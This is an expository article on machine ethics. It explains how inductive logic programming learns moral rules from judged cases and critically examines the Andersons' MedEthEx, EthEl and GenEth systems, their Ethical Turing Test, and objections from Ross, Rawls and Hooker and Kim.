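# Learning Moral Rules from Cases: Inductive Logic Programming, Rule Priorities and the Testing of Learned Norms

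## What it takes to learn a moral rule from cases

Learning a moral rule from cases means working back from judgments to a principle that would have produced them. Someone describes several situations, a person or a court gives a verdict on each, and a learner, usually a computer program, searches for general rules that yield the same verdicts and also cover situations nobody has judged yet. A *case* is a described situation together with its verdict. A *feature* is a morally relevant property in the description, such as harm or consent. Most of the computer work belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how to build systems that can choose acceptable actions, but philosophers were asking how principles relate to particular judgments long before such programs existed.

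The alternative is to write the rules by hand, for example by programming a profession's code of ethics into a machine. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, give the usual objection, which is that codes consist of general principles such as confidentiality, honesty and accountability, whose meaning shifts with the context, and experts can hardly write out in advance the detailed rules that would cover every situation. Judging a particular case is easier. For example, a person who could not state the conditions under which a promise lapses will usually know whether a given promise still binds. Dyoub and colleagues assert the point about experts without testing it, but it is plausible, and it makes verdicts easier to collect than rules.

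Many kinds of machine learning could fit a set of verdicts, but inductive logic programming (ILP) has attracted machine ethicists because it produces if-then rules that a person can read, dispute and correct. Dyoub and colleagues point out that a doctor who recommends surgery on a program's advice may have to defend the recommendation in court, so she needs to know the reasons for it. ILP can also learn from few examples, sometimes only one, according to *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020). This is useful because well-judged moral cases are scarce. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, still makes the argument from readability, and illustrates it with a medical rule whose omissions a reader can easily see: fever and cough, or chills and body aches, indicate flu.

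A learned rule can be readable and still vague. A rule about "harm" is only as clear as the decision about what counts as harm, which a person makes when describing the cases. Some of the vagueness of the old codes therefore remains in the case features.

### The task, and three broken promises

An ILP problem starts from background knowledge B (facts and rules that the learner has before it sees any example), a set of positive examples E+ and a set of negative examples E−. The designer also fixes a hypothesis space, the set of rules that the learner may consider. The task is to find a hypothesis H in that space such that

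- B together with H entails every example in E+;
- B together with H entails no example in E−.

"Entails" means that the conclusion must hold if the premises do. A hypothesis that meets the first condition is *complete*, and one that meets the second is *consistent*. Logicians also call a set of statements "consistent" if it contains no contradiction. *FOLD-R++* (2021), a paper by Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta on a rule learner, also requires B and H to be consistent in this sense.

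Three invented cases are enough to show how the search works. In each, someone has promised to meet a friend and fails to turn up. Ben's and Clara's cases adapt examples from the philosopher W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930).

| Case | Reason for not turning up | Helps someone | Averts an accident | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Would rather stay at home | no | no | wrong |
| Ben | Prevents a serious accident | yes | yes | not wrong |
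| Clara | Does a stranger a favour worth a shade more than the meeting | yes | no | wrong |

The learner has to define "wrong", so Anna and Clara are the positive examples and Ben is the negative one. The table, together with the fact that all three broke a promise, is the background knowledge. A common way to search is from the general to the specific. The most general rule makes every act wrong:

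`wrong(A).`

It covers Anna and Clara, so it is complete, but it also covers Ben, so it is inconsistent. The learner adds a condition, where the sign `:-` reads "if":

`wrong(A) :- breaks_promise(A).`

Nothing changes, since all three broke a promise. It tries a further condition:

`wrong(A) :- breaks_promise(A), not helps_someone(A).`

Ben is now out, but so is Clara, and the rule has become consistent at the price of completeness. The learner backs up and tries the other feature:

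`wrong(A) :- breaks_promise(A), not averts_accident(A).`

This covers Anna and Clara and leaves Ben out. It is complete and consistent, and the search can stop.

Real verdicts contain mistakes and disagreements, so most systems accept a rule that scores well even if it doesn't fit every case. Aleph, a widely used ILP system, scores a rule by default as the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. The first three rules score 1 each, and the last scores 2.

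A rule can fit every case and still be incorrect. The rule `wrong(A) :- not averts_accident(A)` fits the three cases just as well, and it is shorter, which some systems count in a rule's favour. But it makes any act that doesn't avert an accident wrong, including going for a walk. The learner can't reject it, because everyone in the examples broke a promise. Adding a case in which Dan goes for a walk and the verdict is "not wrong" would eliminate it. Other incorrect rules will remain, because infinitely many hypotheses can fit the same examples, as *Learning Description Logic Ontologies. Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?* (2021) notes in its account of ILP. Even a list of the two names, Anna and Clara, is complete and consistent, though it doesn't apply to anyone else.

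The designer narrows the set of possible rules by choosing a hypothesis space. This choice, which ILP researchers call the language bias, determines which features may appear in a rule, how many conditions it may have, and whether it may name individuals. The background knowledge matters as much. Suppose the case descriptions said that Ben and Clara each helped someone but left out the accident. The two would then have identical descriptions and opposite verdicts, and no rule about features could separate them. Cropper and Dumančić call supplying suitable background knowledge a major difficulty for ILP in general, since too little can exclude the right rule and too much can overwhelm the search. In ethics, choosing the background knowledge is itself a moral choice, because it determines what can count as a reason.

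### Duties that can lose

The rule about Ben is a duty with an exception. Ross thought duty really works in close to this way, though he would have described it differently. He rejected Kant's view that the duty to keep promises has no exceptions, and also the view of utilitarians such as G. E. Moore that breaking a promise is justified whenever it produces more good. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and helping another would produce 1,001, Ross thought the promise should be kept. He thought only a much greater disparity, as in Clara's case, would release the promiser.

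His own account rests on what he called *prima facie* duties, a phrase he admitted was misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that these are considerations for or against an act, and not yet what a person must actually do. Ross's list has fidelity (keeping promises, not lying), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, and he did not claim it was complete. An act is a prima facie duty because of one element in its nature, but whether it is a person's actual duty depends on its whole nature. When Ben goes to the accident, his duty to keep his promise is outweighed but still counts. Ross says that people in this situation feel compunction and recognise that they owe the friend something to make up for it.

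Ross also thought that people learn moral principles from particular acts. They first see that a particular act, such as keeping a particular promise, is prima facie right, and only later grasp the general principle by reflecting on such acts. He compared this to a child who finds that two matches and two matches make four, and eventually sees that two and two must make four. ILP also moves from cases to general rules, but its rules are conjectures that the next case may overturn, whereas Ross held that a moral principle is self-evident once grasped.

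Conflicts between duties are harder. Ross thought that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude are generally more binding than the duty to do good, and that the duty not to injure others is more binding than the duty to help them. Beyond that, he saw no general rules for estimating how stringent each duty is, and left the decision to fallible judgment of the particular case. If he was right, a learner might recover the list of duties from verdicts, but not a general ranking of them, because there isn't one. Particularists go further and deny that a feature must always count in the same direction. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen used ILP to try to learn rules for the part of Ross's theory that he thought had none, first in a system named W.D. in 2004 and then in MedEthEx, which they designed to give advice on medical dilemmas.

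### Testing principles against judgments

Ross took the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics but gave no procedure for handling them. John Rawls (1951) supplied one in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where he compared the study of ethics to the study of inductive logic. He first restricts the data to *considered judgments*. The judge must be intelligent, informed and sympathetic, have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, have inquired into the facts and heard the parties, and feel certain of the judgment. Other competent judges must also have decided similar cases in the same way. Rawls admits only real conflicts of interest, which would exclude the case of Anna, Ben and Clara and most of the invented dilemmas in machine ethics.

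The judge must also not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because using the verdict to test that principle would then be circular. This matters for machine learning. If an ethicist labels cases by working through Ross's list, a program can recover the list from those labels, but this is no evidence that Ross was right.

The next step is to find a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. For Rawls, the only way to refute such a set is to produce a considered judgment that the principles fail to yield or that they contradict. This test is close to the ILP conditions of completeness and consistency. He also asks for simplicity and sees no gain in a separate principle for each case, which rules out the bare list of names.

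Matching the verdicts is the first of Rawls's four tests for a principle. The others are whether competent judges come to accept it after open discussion, whether it settles cases that people had found difficult, and whether, when it conflicts with some of the judges' own verdicts, they decide on reflection that those verdicts were mistaken. His example of the last test is the habit of blaming people for traits they could not have avoided even if they had chosen to, which many give up when shown the principle it violates. Rawls later used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state in which principles and judgments have been adjusted to fit each other, and philosophers now use it for the method as well.

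Standard ILP has no step for using learned rules to correct the judgments they came from. A noise-tolerant learner may leave a verdict unexplained because covering it would lower the score, without anyone considering whether the verdict was wrong. People have to make any such corrections themselves.

### What "not" means

The condition `not averts_accident(A)` holds when the program cannot prove that A averts an accident. Logic programmers call this negation as failure. If the program has only the fact that Ben broke his promise, it derives the conclusion that he acted wrongly. If it also has the fact that breaking the promise averted an accident, it no longer derives that conclusion. In classical logic, new premises can add conclusions but cannot remove any. A rule is *defeasible* if its conclusion can be withdrawn when an exception or a stronger rule applies, and Ross's duties are defeasible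 in this sense.

Under this convention, an incomplete record counts against Ben. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes being unable to conclude something from being able to conclude that it is false, and some logic programs have a separate sign for the second. With that stronger sign in the promise rule, the program would classify Ben's act as wrong only after someone had established that no accident was at stake, so the burden of proof would no longer fall on Ben.

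Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic programming language built around rules of this kind. An *answer set* is, roughly, a collection of conclusions that the rules support and that agrees with every "not" used in reaching them. A program may have one answer set, several or none, and a designer can add constraints that exclude unwanted ones. Two duties that block each other give a simple example:

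`keep_promise :- not give_aid.`
`give_aid :- not keep_promise.`

This program has two answer sets, one in which the agent keeps the promise and one in which the agent gives aid. Nothing in the program favours either, so somebody has to supply a priority to resolve the dilemma.

### Four ways to encode a priority

The rule learned earlier expresses the priority as an **exception inside the rule**, so that a broken promise is wrong unless the act averts an accident. The learner needs no numbers, and each new kind of excuse is added as another "not" condition. But once the exception applies, the program derives nothing further from the promise, so it needs another rule to conclude that Ben still owes his friend an apology.

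A **threshold** compares amounts. Breaking the promise is acceptable only if it produces at least *t* more units of good than keeping it. Suppose each meeting was worth 1,000 units, Clara's favour 1,001 and Ben's intervention 50,000. To match the verdicts, *t* must be greater than 1 for Clara and no greater than 49,000 for Ben, so the three cases barely constrain it. Ross gave no figure either, and doubted that anyone could measure good exactly.

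If each duty has a **numerical weight**, the program scores an act by multiplying how far it satisfies or violates each duty by that duty's weight and adding the results. A negative total means that the act is wrong. If fidelity has a weight of 2, beneficence has a weight of 1, and the benefit is 0 for Anna, 1 for Clara and 4 for Ben, breaking the promise scores −2 for Anna, −1 for Clara and +2 for Ben. With only two duties, this is equivalent to a threshold, because the benefit has to exceed the ratio of the weights. The two methods differ when there is a third duty. If Clara's stranger were an old benefactor, and gratitude added 1.5, her total would rise to +0.5 and breaking the promise would become acceptable, though neither beneficence nor gratitude would be enough alone.

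The last possibility is an **explicit order**, in which the ranking is a separate statement:

`wrong(A) :- violates(A,D), not excused(A,D).`
`excused(A,D) :- serves(A,E), supersedes(E,D).`
`supersedes(emergency_aid, promise).`

Ben's act serves emergency aid, which supersedes the promise, while Clara's serves only a favour, which does not. Someone who changes their mind about the ranking needs to alter only the third line. Dyoub and colleagues describe systems that learn a relation of the same name, though it ranks two possible actions in a dilemma, not two duties in general. A ranking of duties ignores degree, however, so emergency aid beats a promise here even when the emergency is small and the promise is solemn.

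All four encodings give the same verdicts on Anna, Ben and Clara, but their verdicts differ on Dora, who breaks the same promise in order to do a stranger a very large favour, worth 5,000 units, when no accident has happened. She acts wrongly under the exception and the order, but not under a threshold of 1,000, or under the weights above if the benefit counts as 3. By choosing the encoding, the designer settles Dora's case, or at least restricts the possible answers, before the learner has seen any example.

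### Three things called an outcome

A learned priority may need revision in light of "outcomes", but writers use that word to mean a verdict on a case, an end state that a designer wants, or what actually happens after an action.

Each new verdict is added to E+ or E−. If an ethicist judges that Dora did nothing wrong, the exception rule is no longer consistent with the examples, and either the rule changes or, under Rawls's fourth test, the ethicist reconsiders the verdict.

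A designer can instead specify an end state, which stays fixed while the rule changes. Cropper and Dumančić give a non-moral example in which the user supplies unsorted lists and their sorted versions, and the learner finds a program that turns one into the other. A designer might likewise specify a society in which nobody leaves an accident unattended and few people miss appointments, and adjust the rule about promises until a simulation produces that society. Success would show that the rule reaches the target, but the designer would have decided beforehand that the target was worth reaching.

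Measured consequences are noisy evidence about the world, since one rescue may fail through bad luck. They are also never complete. Ross argued that proving by induction that right acts are the ones with the best results would require tracing their effects into an unending future, and that the duty to keep a promise does not rest on its results anyway. Consequences can most directly correct the background knowledge. Suppose records from many accidents show that untrained bystanders like Ben get in the way of the ambulance crew and prevent nothing. The fact `averts_accident(ben)` must then be removed, and the same rule now classifies his broken promise as wrong. An ethicist may still hold that Ben did nothing wrong, because he had every reason to think he would help. To accommodate this new verdict, the learner needs a feature for what Ben reasonably believed.

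## Medical and driving dilemmas: principles induced from ethicists' judgments

Ross left conflicts between duties to the judgment of whoever faces them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always claim that the duty supporting it is stronger. The team, a philosopher and two computer scientists, wanted a decision procedure. They began with a program named Jeremy, which applied utilitarianism directly. For each action, the user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was. The program multiplied each pair of estimates and added the results. They dropped utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five, but they kept the idea of using a number to express how far an action satisfies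 or violates a duty.

MedEthEx, the medical adviser that Anderson, Anderson and Armen describe in *MedEthEx* (2006), deals with one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health-care worker recommended and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's list for medical ethics bear on the decision: nonmaleficence (not harming the patient), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. The team chose medicine partly because they believed that biomedical ethicists agree more often than ethicists in other applied fields do.

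### Five patients who refuse treatment

Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably allow severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. Beneficence scores work the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life.

The autonomy scores are more restricted. Trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous when the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Scores of 0 and −2 never occur, because this dilemma always involves autonomy and nobody proposes to treat the patient by force.

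The table lists the five training cases, with scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Case | What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, from an irrational fear of medicines | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +1 | try again | 4, 4, −2 |
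| 2 | The same antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| 3 | A medicine that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| 4 | Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again | 2, 2, −2 |
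| 5 | Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again | 0, 4, −2 |

The team's paper in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* leaves out case 1 and refers to four training cases. The verdicts come from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on deciding for other people, and from the team's own ethicist. Anderson and colleagues describe the ethicist's views as reflecting a general consensus. In training, the same expert estimates the duty scores and then names the right action, so the scores are not independent of the verdicts they are meant to explain.

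### From cases to a principle

The program has to learn when one action is ethically preferable to another, a relation written `supersedes(Action1, Action2)`. Each case supplies a positive example, and swapping its two actions supplies a negative one, which the rule must not cover. For case 1, the negative example is the reversed difference (−4, −4, 2). Five verdicts thus produce ten examples, though the reversals add no new moral judgment.

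A rule consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference for every duty. All bounds start at −4, the lowest possible value, so every action supersedes every other. The program then raises bounds until no negative example satisfies the rule.

For case 1, a single step is enough. Raising the bound for nonmaleficence to −3 excludes the reversed case, where the difference is −4, and keeps the original case, where it is 4.

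Case 2 breaks this rule in both directions. Its difference for nonmaleficence is −4, so the clause misses it, while its reversal (4, 4, −3) gets through. Raising the bound for autonomy to −2 shuts out the reversal and keeps case 1. Case 2 itself now needs a clause of its own, and this clause must not readmit the reversal of case 1, which has an autonomy difference of 2. The bound for autonomy therefore goes up to 3, and the rule after two cases is:

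- nonmaleficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −2; or
- autonomy ≥ 3.

A program that raised the bounds in a different order could arrive at another rule that fits the two cases equally well. The remaining cases force further changes. The reversal of case 3, for instance, passes the clause with the nonmaleficence bound. Anderson and colleagues report a final rule with four clauses, given here without the bounds of −4, which exclude nothing:

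- autonomy ≥ 3; or
- nonmaleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1; or
- nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2; or
- beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2.

In this dilemma, the clause that starts with autonomy and the one that starts with nonmaleficence ≥ −1 yield "accept", and the other two yield "try again". The worker should therefore challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forfeit a great benefit. A user can also trace a recommendation back through its clause to the case that produced it. If the program advises a nurse to speak to a patient again, she could learn that the advice is based on the case of the man who denied having cancer, and decide for herself whether her patient resembles him.

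### Why weights fail, and when they would not

The obvious alternative is to give each duty a numerical weight. Anderson and colleagues state that linear weights cannot express how these duties are related, and for the five cases as scored they are right. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The preferred action must come out ahead in every case, so:

- case 2 requires 3*a* − 4*n* − 4*b* > 0, which means that *n* + *b* is less than 0.75*a*;
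- case 4 requires 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0, which means that *n* + *b* is greater than *a*.

Both can hold only if *a* is negative, which would mean that respecting a patient's wishes counts against an action. But case 3 requires *a* to be greater than *b*, and case 5 requires *b* to be greater than half of *a*. Together these make *a* greater than half of itself, which is possible only if *a* is positive, so no set of weights fits.

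The conclusion depends on one number, however. In case 2 the autonomy difference is 3, only one point more than for the patients whose refusals rest on fear, rumour or denial. Suppose an ethicist thought that pressing a man to act against his considered religious convictions was much worse than pressing a man who has believed a rumour, and set the difference at 5. Weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.5 for nonmaleficence and 0.6 for beneficence would then fit all the cases:

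| Case | Weighted difference in favour of the verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2.4 − 2 = 2.4 |
| 2 | −2 − 2.4 + 5 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 − 1.2 + 2 = 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 + 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 |

Any difference above 4 would make a fit possible. The designers also chose the scale, which runs from −2 to +2 and so allows no difference that large. The lower-bound rule would be the same whether the difference was 3 or 5, because a clause with the bound "autonomy ≥ 3" depends only on the order of the scores, whereas weights depend on the distances between them.

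Weights would also fit the original scores if the program could add a fixed number of points to one action. With 9 points added for trying again, a weight of 6 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties reproduce all five verdicts. The `supersedes` relation excludes this because it compares two actions only by their duty scores. The failure of weights therefore depends on the scores and the form of the rule, and is little evidence about how duties combine. Setting the scores also requires a contestable moral judgment about how much worse it is to challenge a fully autonomous refusal.

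### What the induction adds

If harm and benefit can each be at stake to degree 0, 1 or 2, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, the dilemma has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The training set includes answers for five of them. Without further assumptions, each of the other 13 could have either answer, so there are 2^13 = 8,192 ways to complete the list.

Most of these are absurd. Under one of them, the worker would press a patient to avoid moderate harm but not to avoid severe harm. One can reasonably assume that more harm or benefit at stake never weakens the case for trying again, and that more autonomy never strengthens it. Lower bounds build in much the same assumption, because raising a difference can never make a clause false.

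Case 2 then settles all nine of the fully autonomous refusals. If the worker should accept such a refusal when death is likely and the treatment would bring great benefit, she should accept it when less is at stake. The refusals that are not fully autonomous look like this:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | accept (follows from case 3) | accept (case 3) | try again (case 5) |
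| **Some harm** | open | try again (case 4) | try again (follows) |
| **Severe harm** | open | try again (follows) | try again (case 1) |

The five verdicts and the assumption determine the answers to 16 of the 18 cases, and anyone could work out the 11 new ones by hand. In the other two cases, the treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's life, as a tablet that lowers the risk of a stroke might. Severe harm cannot give a weaker reason to try again than moderate harm, so only three options remain: the worker tries again in both cases, in neither, or only when the harm is severe.

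Under MedEthEx's principle, the worker tries again in both cases. The training cases don't support Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, although Anderson and colleagues see support for it in the principle, which allows a challenge for any harm but only for a great loss of benefit. Two other rules also fit the five verdicts. Under one, the worker tries again only for severe harm, so harm and benefit count equally, and two points of either or one of each are enough. Under the other, she tries again in neither case, so benefit counts for more, since a great loss of benefit is enough by itself and harm never is.

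The team explain that the program arrived at the first because their implementation favors clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The clause that covers the cancer patient needed no bound on beneficence, so the program set none. The team also report that the finished principle gives the right answers in the cases outside the training set. If ethicists were asked about patients with harm but no benefit at stake, their verdicts would be the evidence for Ross. The program's contribution was to pick out a conjecture for them to check.

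### A principle at work in elder care

The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, an elder care program that reminds patients to take their medication and decides when to tell an overseer, probably a doctor, that a patient has refused. Notifying the overseer takes the place of trying again. The overseer enters when the dose is due, the most harm that could come from missing it, the most good that could come from taking it, and the number of hours before that harm occurs or that good is lost. As time passes, the program raises the duty scores for reminding and notifying and lowers those for staying silent. It reminds the patient when reminding is preferable under the principle, and it notifies the overseer if the patient ignores the reminders and the scores have risen far enough.

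MedEthEx gives advice that a health-care worker can ignore, but EthEl acts on its result. In Scientific American, the Andersons describe putting the same kind of principle into a robot, which uses it to work out how often to remind a patient. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later ran a learned principle on a simulated and a real elder-care robot.

Applying the same principle to both dilemmas assumes that telling a doctor about a refusal intrudes on the patient in the same way as asking the patient again. The dilemmas have the same form, but whether they should get the same scores is a moral question that critics have since disputed.

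### GenEth: contradictions as a source of new duties

The designers of MedEthEx fixed the three duties and their scales before training. Anderson and Anderson (2014; journal version 2018) removed this restriction in *GenEth*, a program that builds its list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist. GenEth uses the same lower bounds on duty differences as MedEthEx, but starts with no duties and a principle that makes all actions equally preferable. The ethicist describes a case, names its relevant features and their degrees, and states which action is better. For each feature, the program infers a duty to maximise or minimise it.

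The most original part of the method is how it handles contradictions. When two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the range of degrees for an existing feature. In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson tested an early version in 2013 with a medication-reminder dialogue that shows how this works.

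In the first case, a patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it. The ethicist judges that the system should notify the overseer, and harm becomes a feature, with a duty to minimise it. In the second, a patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the system should not notify. The ethicist enters benefit as a feature. Because the program's only evidence about benefit is that the better action lacks it, the program infers a duty to *minimise* benefit, which the ethicist rejects. The preferred action then has nothing in its favour, so the program prompts for a feature that makes not notifying better, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

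The third patient refuses a medicine that would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist judges that the overseer should be notified. Benefit and autonomy have the same scores as in the previous case, so the two cases contradict each other. The ethicist resolves this by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. GenEth has now reproduced MedEthEx's principle for a new dilemma, using duties and scales that came from the dialogue. A fourth patient, again offered the small benefit, does not respond to the reminder. The ethicist wants the overseer notified, which creates another contradiction, so she adds a new feature, interaction, with a duty to maximise it.

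This brings ILP somewhat closer to reflective equilibrium, since each contradiction gives the ethicist a chance to reconsider a verdict. But an ethicist who doesn't want to change a verdict can always find another feature that distinguishes the conflicting cases, and with enough features any set of verdicts becomes consistent.

The program can show that something must change, but the ethicist chooses the repair, and different repairs lead to different rules. She could have lowered the silent patient's autonomy score, reasoning that someone who says nothing hasn't made a decision for the system to respect. Instead she created a duty of interaction, and the learned principle gained a clause that makes an advantage in interaction sufficient reason to notify, whatever the other duties require.

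### A driving principle that points both ways

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the 2014 version with a car that can take control from its driver. They use six cases and five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The numbers below are again differences in favour of the preferred action.

| Situation | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
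|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves to a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver keeps drifting out of lane, nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
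| Driver goes far over the limit without excuse | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The principle that GenEth learned from these cases makes an action preferable if its advantage over the alternative meets any of five conditions:

- lane ≥ 1;
- collision ≥ 1;
- harm ≥ 1;
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1;
- lane, autonomy, speed and harm all ≥ −1.

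The principle covers all six cases and none of their reversals. The Andersons summarise it as advice to stay in lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

Now suppose a person steps into the road and the car can avoid hitting them only by swerving out of its lane. Swerving scores −1 for lane and +1 for preventing harm, and staying in lane scores the opposite. Swerving therefore has an advantage of 2 in preventing harm, which makes it preferable under the harm condition, while staying has an advantage of 2 in keeping the lane, which makes it preferable under the lane condition. Because the principle makes each action preferable to the other, they are equally preferable in GenEth's terms, and the car may run the person over. Making the harm worse doesn't change this result, because the lane condition contains no bound on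 harm. The collision condition also has no bound on harm, so under the principle, hitting a parked car to spare a pedestrian is no better than hitting the pedestrian.

None of the six cases sets lane-keeping against harm. Each training case only requires the program to exclude the reversal of that case, and because the program searches for the most general rule, it leaves every other bound as low as it can. The Andersons acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases will not cover everything an assisted car might face, and they expect further cases to refine it. Adding the swerving case with the verdict "swerve" would force the program to add a bound on harm to the lane condition. GenEth can suggest combinations of duties that its cases have not yet covered, but until someone enters the swerving case, the principle returns an answer without any sign that it is unreliable.

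The gap also undermines the Andersons' claim that a machine could use such principles to sort its possible actions from best to worst. Sorting works only if preference is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose the car can drive on in its lane and severely injure the person (lane +1, harm −2), swerve and keep them entirely safe (lane −1, harm +2), or brake hard in its lane and keep them nearly safe (lane +1, harm +1). Under the principle, driving on and swerving are equally preferable, as are swerving and braking, but braking is strictly better than driving on. No ranking of the three actions is therefore consistent with the principle.

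MedEthEx's rule has the same weakness, but it doesn't show in the refusal dilemma, because trying again is never worse than accepting the refusal on either harm or benefit. If one action prevented a moderate harm and the other brought a great benefit, with autonomy equal, the rule's clauses would make each action preferable to the other. Anderson and colleagues hoped to see whether the principle worked in other dilemmas with the same duties, but it would fail in this one.

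### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test to evaluate GenEth's principles, modelled on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The system and an ethicist respond to the same dilemmas, and the system passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. The test uses ethicists rather than ordinary people to hold the system to a higher standard.

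The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains in which GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminding, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had been trained on 60% of the questions. In driving, for example, six of the eight questions were the training cases. The two new ones described a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with nobody behind.

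Five ethicists answered, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) agreed with the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed on every question. The Andersons expected this for the training cases and found it reassuring for the others, but it mostly shows that the principles reproduce the views of the person who helped to make them. The other four disagreed with the system on three, three, four and seven questions, so without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

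That is still well above chance for a choice between two actions, and a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on every question. However, the total combines agreement on training cases with agreement on new ones. Agreement on the training cases shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, which matters because the method depends on a consensus. Only the other 40% of the questions test whether a principle extends correctly to new cases, and about 11 questions across four domains is a small sample.

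Disagreements were most frequent in the domain of treatment refusals, the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. The team had chosen that dilemma's field for its unusual degree of agreement. The Andersons respond that a machine is less likely to operate in such a sensitive area, and they point to the clearer consensus in the other three domains.

They also suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features more clearly would improve the result. Agreement would probably rise, but the test would also become easier, because an ethicist who is told that a refusal is "not fully autonomous" and that "some harm" will follow has been given most of the analysis. In a hospital, someone has to arrive at those descriptions first, and two careful people may disagree about whether a depressed, resigned patient is deciding autonomously.

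### Should ethicists' intuitions be the data?

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) accept that machines need principles, and that these must protect people's dignity as well as their welfare, but they object to deriving the principles from intuitions. They write that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant features of the situation. They don't think professional ethicists' intuitions are any more reliable. They add that a main reason for building autonomous vehicles is to avoid accidents caused by human error, so it would be odd to base the vehicles' ethics on unreliable human judgment.

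The experiments are a real problem for any method that treats verdicts as data, including Rawls's. The evidence about ethicists is weaker. Hooker and Kim infer that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave in line with their beliefs. A philosopher can judge a case well and still fail to act on that judgment. The comparison with driving is also loose, since most accidents aren't caused by the driver's mistaken view about the value of life.

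Their other main objection is that the value of a person's autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people would profit from violating it. Suppose, for example, that a company could please the press and raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the Andersons' system can avoid endorsing the plan only by scoring the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, whereas with one shareholder −2 would be enough.

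This is a good argument against adding up scores, but MedEthEx doesn't add them. Its clause for fully autonomous refusals bounds autonomy but not the other duties, so the religious patient may refuse the antibiotic however much good it would do him. A similar bound could protect the manager however many shareholders stood to gain. The example does show that the scale is crude, because Anderson and colleagues combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single score between −2 and +2, and the method doesn't specify how to convert 10,000 small gains into such a score.

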